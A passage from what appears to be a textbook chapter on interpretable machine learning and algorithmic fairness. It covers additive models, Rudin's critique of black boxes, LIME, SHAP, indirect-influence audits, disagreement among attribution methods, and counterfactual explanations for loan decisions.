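A doctor can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates this on a pneumonia model and smooths a sudden jump in predicted risk at about age 86, which could have led slightly younger patients to miss care. Editing a finished additive model doesn't change its other curves, whereas retraining it without asthma might let a related input such as wheezing take over part of the effect. But the data include too few asthmatics who went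 without special care to determine the right replacement value. Setting the term to zero gives asthmatics an average risk, which is probably still too low.

The same problem appeared outside that project. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to pneumonia records from 1989 and found that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. These associations appeared whichever type of model they used. In intensive-care records spanning three decades, the risk of death fell once a patient's blood sodium passed 150 units, a level at which doctors treat it more aggressively. Any accurate model trained on such data will learn patterns like these, but an additive model at least lets a doctor see them.

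### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use interpretable models from the start instead of adding post-hoc explanations to black boxes. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

Rudin's main objection is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If a simple copy always matched the black box, one could use the copy instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten. Even a copy with the right outputs may rely on different inputs. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a copy that uses race might match a model that does not, and lead someone to tell a defendant that the model predicted an arrest "because they are black". She thinks ProPublica made this error when it fitted its own formula, with race as an input, to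 the COMPAS scores.

She has practical objections too. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is and leaves the judge to take that into account, but a judge who can't see the formula may not know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If each one has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A three-line rule list needs far fewer inputs, so there are fewer chances for error.

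The objection that explanations are unfaithful to the model is strongest against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as that a particular applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin replies that such statements are rarely enough, because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, and calculating it from the database may leave out relevant facts.

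Some of her examples are also about secrecy more than complexity. She says COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. But the owner has little reason to, and a company could hardly charge for the four lines above. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. This seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence regulators need before they ban anything.

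### What readability costs in accuracy

The stronger rule would exclude more black boxes if interpretable models often performed equally well. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful variables. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

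In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) define and measure the accuracy lost by requiring a model to be readable. On training data this loss can never be negative, because the best model of any kind is at least as accurate as the best readable one. Rudin claims that the loss is often close to zero on real problems.

Recent benchmarks suggest that the loss of accuracy from using a readable model is usually small for tabular data, but not always zero. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model on a large collection of tabular tasks, against 29 other methods for predicting quantities and 32 for predicting classes. It ranked in the top third, a good result for a readable model, but several methods did better. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds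 that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, although boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data. The strongest new methods are transformers, the type of network behind language models, adapted to tables. According to *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), the best of them work only on fairly small datasets and are poorly suited to interpretable modelling.

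*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built from boosted trees did best at predicting quantities, along with a method that searches for short formulas. Methods that aim for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

These results also depend on what counts as readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps in the most accurate additive models are too irregular to check properly against expert knowledge. Koike replaced each one with a smooth surface with a single peak, and on six datasets the simpler model matched ordinary GAMs and came close to GA²Ms. A benchmark that counts every additive model as interpretable probably understates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model that a doctor could inspect.

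Readable models are much harder to build for images and text, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing on its own. Rudin's best counterexample is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. The comparisons are the model's real calculation, but another network computes the similarities, and no reader can follow that step. No readable model can summarise a medical record or answer questions about a contract the way a large language model can. A developer could have a language model extract facts from the text and feed them into a scorecard, but only the scorecard would be readable.

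### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin offers a technical reason why simple models so often do well. Call the *Rashomon set* all the models in some class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $L$ is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one, $\hat{f}$:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon\}.$$

When data is limited, a great many models often fit it about equally well, and if that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory, not a proof. If the theory is true, one would expect many methods to perform almost equally well, as they do on the Broward County data.

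The models in the set may treat individuals quite differently. Suppose two lending models each misclassify 100 of 1,000 applicants. If their mistakes fall on different people, they give different decisions for 200 applicants. Each might wrongly approve 50 people, but the first might refuse 40 creditworthy people in group A and 10 in group B, while the second refuses 25 in each. The lender could then reduce the gap between the groups without losing accuracy by choosing the second model.

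American law gives employers a reason to look for less discriminatory practices. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps of a disparate impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The claimant first shows that a neutral-looking practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group. The employer may then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would have met that need equally well without undue hardship.

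A company that defends its model as accurate is at legal risk if an equally accurate and fairer one exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports that by late 2024 several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such models during development. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate impact enforcement, but private claimants can still sue under Title VII.

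Papers disagree somewhat about how much such a search achieves. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) concludes that it is well worth doing, provided that the developer deliberately looks for fairness instead of picking any accurate model. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) is more cautious, and lists fairer models of equal accuracy among several "promises" of the Rashomon set that may not hold in practice. Luck is one risk, because if a developer tries thousands of models on one sample and keeps the fairest, some of its apparent fairness will probably vanish with new applicants. The developer therefore needs to test that model again on fresh data.

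Claimants are in a weaker position than developers, because they rarely have the company's data, computers or model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes to estimate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness with scaling laws, which extrapolate from small training runs to large ones. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) calls for faster ways to search the Rashomon set, so that lawyers can use them in court. The search is currently easiest for interpretable models. Semenova and Zhong's 2026 FAccT tutorial had participants examine a set of nearly optimal models and see how different criteria led them to different choices.

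### Whether people use readable models well

A readable model helps only if people read it correctly. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of supposedly interpretable models by hand. Participants made more mistakes as the number of operations rose.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether readable models lead to better decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices on Manhattan's Upper West Side, or scaled-down versions of them, with help from a model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and with its formula either displayed or hidden, while a comparison group had no model. The two-input formula was

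$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Everyone who was given a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in their estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

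People who saw the formula of a two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people given an eight-input model whose formula was hidden. But their own estimates followed the model no more closely (p = 0.5), even though copying it would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate.

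The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would correct the formula's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula valued it at about $1.5 million because it counted every bathroom at full price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

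In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and afterwards those with a visible formula did no worse on the odd apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of 800 new participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again, but with it the difference disappeared.

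This is good evidence that displaying a formula can do harm, though the participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a doctor with a familiar scorecard may behave differently. It doesn't undermine the pneumonia case, where experts studied the model before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves designed their traps by reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They suggest warning users about unusual cases and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

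Experts can also be too trusting. *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, a talk by Wortman Vaughan, describes a study that gave data scientists faulty data along with either an additive model or SHAP, a popular post-hoc method. One participant saw that being exactly 38 had the strongest positive effect on income, could not think why, and decided that it made sense. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, those with the additive model answered more questions about the graphs correctly. Participants who saw importance values that the researchers had altered found the explanations less reasonable, but became no more suspicious of the model.

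## Tracing a prediction to the input features

A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. For example, a refused applicant might learn that her debts lowered her score by 0.12 and her postcode by 0.03. SHAP, which some data scientists trusted too readily in Wortman Vaughan's study, and an older method called LIME both produce such numbers. Both need only black-box access, so developers can use them on models too large to read. However, there are several reasonable ways to define a contribution, and they can give different numbers for the same model and applicant.

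### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a message.
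2. Send each copy to the model and record the output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

The linear model $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for copy $z$, and $z'$ lists which parts of the original case $x$ the copy keeps. $D$ is the distance between the copy and $x$, and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.

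The choice of $\sigma$ can change the explanation. Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.01 for each extra $1,000 of income up to $60,000 and is flat above that. For an applicant on $50,000, copies at $45,000 and $55,000 give a slope of 0.01, the correct value at her income. A line through copies at $30,000 and $70,000 gives 0.0075, a slope the score doesn't have at any income. The copies are also random, so two runs can give somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this kind of uncertainty in LIME.

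*FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) presents an open-source toolbox that splits such explanations into separate steps, so that a developer can replace one step without rewriting the rest. For example, she could fit a small decision tree instead of a linear model in step 4.

LIME is good at finding cases where a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. As in the pneumonia case, an accuracy test could not expose this problem. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

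LIME also cannot express some patterns. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image regions will explain why. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the black box on the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values and SHAP

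Unlike LIME's coefficients, Shapley values have to add up to the prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose a lender's model uses income and debt, and its average approval probability is 0.30. If we know only the applicant's income, the expected probability is 0.50. If we know only her debt, it is 0.40, and if we know both, it is 0.80. What each input adds depends on which one we learn first:

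| | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.50, the gap between 0.80 and 0.30. On their own, income and debt would add 0.20 and 0.10. The other 0.20 comes from their combination, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

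With $n$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the expected output when we know only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction; a missing input contributes zero; and if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's contribution does not fall. This uniqueness result is probably the best argument for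 SHAP, but it applies only after someone has chosen $v$.

Computing the values exactly is slow. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 subsets, and each one needs its own estimate of the expected output. Kernel SHAP samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but with the weights

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

which make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With four inputs, a subset of one or three inputs has weight 0.25 and a subset of two has 0.125, so the regression depends most on what happens when the model has almost nothing or almost everything. There are shortcuts for particular models. In a linear model with independent inputs, the value for input $j$ is just $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average. Deep SHAP works backwards through a neural network, combining values for its small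 components.

The other approximation matters more for fairness. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP has to supply a value. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the average output among people who share the applicant's known values. That average is hard to estimate, so they assumed that the inputs were independent and drew the missing values from the whole population. As a result, SHAP may run the model on data for people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

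Developers also average the absolute SHAP values over many people to rank the inputs for the model as a whole. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) illustrates both uses with a model that predicts urinary tract infections in children. One chart shows how each input moved a single child's risk away from the average, and another ranks the inputs across all the children. The ranking doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the scores, so an input that raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2 ranks the same as one that raises them all by 0.2.

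### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, had already used Shapley values in this way a year before SHAP. Their method lets an investigator choose what to explain, which can be one person's decision, the approval rate of a group, or the gap between two groups. If $Q$ is that quantity, the influence of input $i$ is

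$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

The second term is the same quantity after replacing everyone's value of input $i$ with a random draw from the population.

One example is a model that helps a moving company decide whom to hire. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are strongly correlated, and it approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, and the approval rate does not change. When she randomises lifting ability instead, the rate rises. She can conclude that the model uses lifting ability but not gender, which could support the employer's defence in a disparate impact case.

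Changing one input at a time often doesn't show which inputs mattered, because no single change alters the prediction. For example, if a model approves only people who are both old and rich, changing only the age or only the wealth of someone young and poor won't get her approved. In the Adult Income data, more than half of the 19,537 people whom Datta and colleagues examined had no single input that could change their result. Datta and colleagues therefore randomised sets of inputs together and used the Shapley value to divide each set's influence among its inputs.

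One personal report concerns "Mr. X", a 23-year-old from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344 whom the model classed as a low earner. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were low earners, so he might well have suspected that the model classed him this way because of his ethnicity or country of origin. The report attributed the result mainly to his marital status, family relationship and education.

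### When the model uses a proxy

Datta and colleagues also trained classifiers on Adult Income with and without sex as an input. With logistic regression, the influence of sex fell from 0.036 to zero when they removed it, but the measured disparity between men and women barely changed, from 0.286 to 0.295. The second classifier did not use sex, but its other inputs carried much the same information.

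A small example shows why Shapley values have trouble with this. Suppose a model outputs 1 for people in postcode 1 and 0 for people in postcode 0. Everyone in postcode 1 belongs to group 1, everyone in postcode 0 belongs to group 0, and the two groups are equally common. Group membership is in the data, but the model never uses it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through this case with neutral labels.

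Take a person in postcode 1. Her output is 1 and the average is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to explain. If we know only her group, there are two ways to fill in the postcode:

- Draw it from the whole population. The expected output stays at 0.5, so group membership adds nothing whether it comes first or second. Its value is 0, and the postcode gets the whole 0.5. This is the marginal Shapley value.
- Draw it from people in her group. They all live in postcode 1, so the expected output is 1. Group membership adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25, and the postcode gets the other 0.25. This is the conditional Shapley value.

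The marginal version measures whether the software's output would change if somebody altered one input and left the others alone. The conditional version measures how much knowing that fact about a person helps us predict the output. A lender accused of putting race into its formula could defend itself with the marginal version. But someone who suspects redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood to exclude a racial group, will learn little from a marginal score of zero for race.

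Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one for explaining a model, because a program's inputs cause its output regardless of what causes what in the outside world. On their view, SHAP's approximation is better than the definition it approximates. The conditional value can give credit to an input the model doesn't use if that input is correlated with one it does use. For example, shoe size would get 0.25 if it happened to match the postcode perfectly.

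*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which also gives an input credit for effects that pass through other inputs. If group membership determines where people can live, then setting a person's group also sets her postcode, and group membership gets 0.25. If something else determines both group and postcode, group membership gets 0. This version is closer to what people want to know about discrimination, but it needs a causal model of society, which brings the same problems that counterfactual fairness has.

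Real data rarely contain exact copies of an input, so attributions usually spread the credit over several partly related inputs. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the split between race and ZIP code, or between income and gender, can be technically correct and still mislead people about the source of discrimination. The survey adds that minority groups may get less reliable explanations because they often lie in sparse regions of the data, where LIME's results vary more and SHAP is more likely to query the model on unrealistic cases.

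### Measuring indirect influence

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, designed an audit for the redlining case. Instead of randomising race, they alter all the other inputs until nobody could predict race from them, and then check how much worse the model performs. They define the indirect influence of feature $i$ as

$$II(i) = \text{acc}(X, Y, f) - \text{acc}(X \setminus_{\epsilon} X_i, Y, f),$$

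the model's accuracy on the original data minus its accuracy on the altered data. The subscript $\epsilon$ sets how badly any attempt to predict the feature from the altered data must fail. The model itself stays as it was, so the auditor doesn't need permission to retrain it.

The alteration should remove as little other information as possible. Suppose three people in group A earn $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and three in group B earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The procedure replaces each person's income with the midpoint between the incomes at that person's rank in the two groups. Both groups then have incomes of $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. Income no longer reveals anyone's group, but the model can still use the income ranking within each group.

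In the postcode example, this method gives group membership a large influence. After the alteration both groups have the same mix of postcodes, so the model's output matches its original output only half the time:

| Method | Result for group membership | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | Whether the model uses the input directly |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.25 | How much the input reveals about the output |
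| Indirect-influence audit | Agreement falls from 100% to 50% | How far the model depends on information about the group, through any input |

Adler and colleagues tested their audit on invented data in which feature B was twice feature A and feature C was the negative of A. A decision tree trained on the data used only A. An earlier audit of direct influence correctly found that scrambling B or C did not change the tree's predictions. When the new audit removed the information in B or C from every column, agreement with the original predictions fell to 53%. On the Adult Income dataset, race had only a small influence on all three types of model they tried, even counting its influence through proxies.

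The audit alters the other inputs one at a time, so a model might still recover race from a combination of them, and the audit may understate how much the model relies on race. A large result doesn't prove redlining either. If one group earns less, removing information about the group also changes the incomes, so a lender that considers only income will appear to depend heavily on race. Accuracy is also a poor measure of an input's influence when the model is inaccurate. The results for German Credit were so noisy that Adler and colleagues instead measured agreement with the model's original predictions, which ranked the inputs much more clearly.

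### How often the methods disagree

Practitioners usually run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

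Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on the gradient, which is the rate at which a model's output changes as an input changes. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they examined how each pair of methods ranked the seven inputs. Ten of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the inputs one method ranked high tended to be those the other ranked low. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels.

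Some of the disagreement between methods is less alarming than it sounds, because they measure different things. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for each extra $1,000 of income and subtracts 0.005 for each extra $1,000 of debt. An applicant has exactly average income and $20,000 more debt than average. The gradient correctly ranks income first, since a dollar of income changes the score twice as much as a dollar of debt. SHAP, also correctly, gives income 0 and debt −0.10, since she differs from the average applicant only in debt. The gradient methods in the study split in roughly this way. Two that measure the slope agreed with each other, and so did two that also multiply the slope by the input or its distance from a baseline, but the two pairs disagreed.

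Users mostly don't choose an explanation method by the question they want to answer. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. When a disagreement involved Kernel SHAP, participants picked it 66.7% of the time. In 86% of answers about how they settle such conflicts in their own work, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

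*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be wrong. Other research has found that a model's owner can make a flawed model's attributions look acceptable, so an outside auditor should not rely on attributions the owner supplies.

### What attributions cannot tell an applicant

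A refused applicant who wants to know whether earning more would help cannot tell from the sign of the attribution for income. A positive value does not mean that more income would raise the score.

Suppose a model scores applicants using only their income. The Shapley value of income is then the applicant's score minus the average score. If two models both give an applicant 0.6 and both average 0.4 over the population, income gets +0.2 in each, even if a slightly higher income would raise her score in one model and lower it in the other. The attribution compares her score with the population average, so it doesn't show how her score would respond to a small change in income.

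Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version. It covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, and *linear*, meaning that when a model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own curve. SHAP is both, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case. Suppose someone uses such attributions to decide between two claims about a model, for example that more income helps or that it hurts. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then any rule she uses satisfies

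$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where both are worst-case rates of getting the answer right, one for each claim. A coin toss already achieves equality. If her rule is guaranteed to recognise at least 80% of the time that income helps, there are models where income hurts and the rule will still tell her, about 80% of the time or more, that it helps.

Neural networks easily meet the "rich enough" condition because their output can change shape in one region without changing elsewhere. The condition excludes linear models, where attributions work well. Because a worst-case theorem could be harmless in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and moved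 each feature by up to 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

The proposed remedy is to query the model many times. For example, someone with access to the model can find out what a higher income would do by changing the income and resubmitting the application. This takes more queries, but it directly measures the effect of the change. Despite the theorem, Shapley values still serve their original purpose of showing exactly how a score differs from the average under the chosen $v$, but it is a mistake to use them as advice on what to change.

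*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated, but that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed. A lender, for example, would give one number to postcode and race together instead of a separate number to each.

### Using attributions to look for discrimination

Datta and colleagues tested whether their method could detect discrimination they had planted. They assigned random ZIP codes to people in the Adult Income data, then gave everyone in the protected group a negative decision in a growing share of those ZIP codes. The measured influence of sex rose almost in step with that share. This is encouraging, but the planted rule used sex directly, which makes the discrimination easier to detect.

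A more recent test can also detect proxies. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes an "Equal Treatment Inspector". It calculates Shapley values for every person, leaving out the protected attribute, and trains a second model to predict that attribute from those values. If the second model has an AUC clearly above 0.5, the first model is using its inputs differently for different groups. In the postcode example, everyone in group 1 has a postcode attribution of +0.5 and everyone in group 0 has −0.5, so the second model would predict the group perfectly, although group membership itself has an attribution of zero. The investigator can then explain the second model to find which inputs reveal the group.

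The test is so strict that a lender using only income would fail it whenever incomes differed between groups. It is harder to pass than demographic parity, because group differences in two attributions can cancel out in the total score. It is therefore best used to find inputs that need a justification.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide a measured gap between groups among the input features. On the same census data that Datta and colleagues used, it attributes the gap between men and women to age, working hours and marital status. Datta and colleagues had also found that marital status influenced the gap more than sex did. The agreement between two different methods supports the finding that marital status contributes to the gap, but neither method can determine whether it is an acceptable basis for the prediction.

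On this evidence, attributions can reveal a discriminatory model when an investigator analyses them across many people and includes proxies for protected attributes. An attribution for one applicant is much weaker evidence of discrimination.

### How explanations affect people's judgments

Attributions could also help the people affected by a model, or the staff who use it, notice unfairness. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on decisions such as loans and insurance. They compared four styles of explanation: how much each input counted, what change would have altered the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same categories. The style affected participants' judgments of the decisions mainly when they could compare several styles. Those who saw only one judged largely by the scenario. Binns and colleagues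 concluded that there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used the COMPAS data to show similar styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. Participants considered some explanations less fair than others even when they described the same model, so whether a decision seems fair depends partly on how it is explained. Explanations of a single case were better at revealing unequal treatment of particular defendants, whereas explanations of the whole model tended to raise participants' confidence in it. Their reactions also depended on their prior views on whether algorithms should make such decisions.

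Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people use attributions. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They were shown a model's recommendations, with the words that had influenced the model highlighted. The highlighting did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were clearly about gender and irrelevant to the job, but they followed the model more, including its stereotyped mistakes, when the words looked relevant.

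Proxies are a serious problem for anyone who hopes explanations will let staff catch bias, because a proxy usually looks relevant. A loan officer will probably object to "gender: −0.2", but "years in current job: −0.2" looks like an ordinary lending criterion, even if the model has learned to penalise women who took time off to raise children.

### Explaining the model and explaining the pattern

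An attribution can be correct and still leave out the most important part of the explanation. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses a model that predicts hospital readmission and underestimates the risk for one racial group. An attribution might identify last year's healthcare costs as the main reason for a patient's low score. But members of this group have often been unable to afford care, so their low costs may be a sign of untreated illness. The attribution can't show this because the model's calculation doesn't include the reason costs were low.

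Smart and Kasirzadeh want such cases to come with a "socio-structural" explanation, one that refers to the institutions, economic conditions and norms around the model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" doesn't fully explain her grade, since several students might have done so. She got the A because her paper was the best and the teacher allowed only one A. A feature attribution resembles the first explanation because it lists facts about the individual and leaves out the social structure that helped determine the result.

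The objection is correct. Someone who looked only at the attribution might check that the hospital had recorded the costs accurately and stop there. Smart and Kasirzadeh would ask why costs stand in for health at all, which leads to a different fix. However, socio-structural explanations are easier to dispute than attributions, and they need evidence from outside the model, such as how many people in each group went without treatment, which is usually harder to get than SHAP values. The attribution remains useful for showing which of a model's many inputs to investigate.

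Most defenders of attribution now make fairly modest claims for it. Datta and colleagues call their method a diagnostic tool and leave the definition of fairness to others. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that interpretability work often helped build trust between colleagues, for instance when data scientists and managers compared their understanding of a model. The strongest case for attribution is probably finding bugs, such as a model's reliance on the word "Posting", because the developer can check a suspicion by changing the data and testing the model again. An applicant with a printed list of reasons cannot do this, so an interpretable model would be safer for her where one performs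 well enough. Checking is also harder for a company that buys scores from another firm and cannot query the model, and for anyone trying to trace a language model's answer to single words.

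## Counterfactual explanations and ways to change a decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. A loan applicant could eventually find this out herself if she could resubmit her application repeatedly with small changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who earns £30,000 and is refused a loan, but would have got it on £45,000. Unlike a feature attribution, this explanation specifies the income the applicant would have needed, and anyone with black-box access to the model can check it.

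Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Getting a better decision is the hardest of these, because the applicant has to act on the explanation in a world that the model only partly describes.

### Finding the nearest approved input

The method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that produces the desired score. It solves

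$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $x$ is the applicant's real data, $x'$ the altered data, $f$ the model's score and $y'$ the score she needs. The first term grows when the altered data miss the target, and the distance $d$ grows as they move away from her real data. A program solves for $x'$ with a small $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, and the lender can offer her several of them.

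Take a lender with the rule

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 1,$$

with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars and approval at 0 or above. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $30,000 scores 8 − 9 − 1 = −2. She would reach 0 with $10,000 more income, or with about $6,700 less debt (two thirds of a unit).

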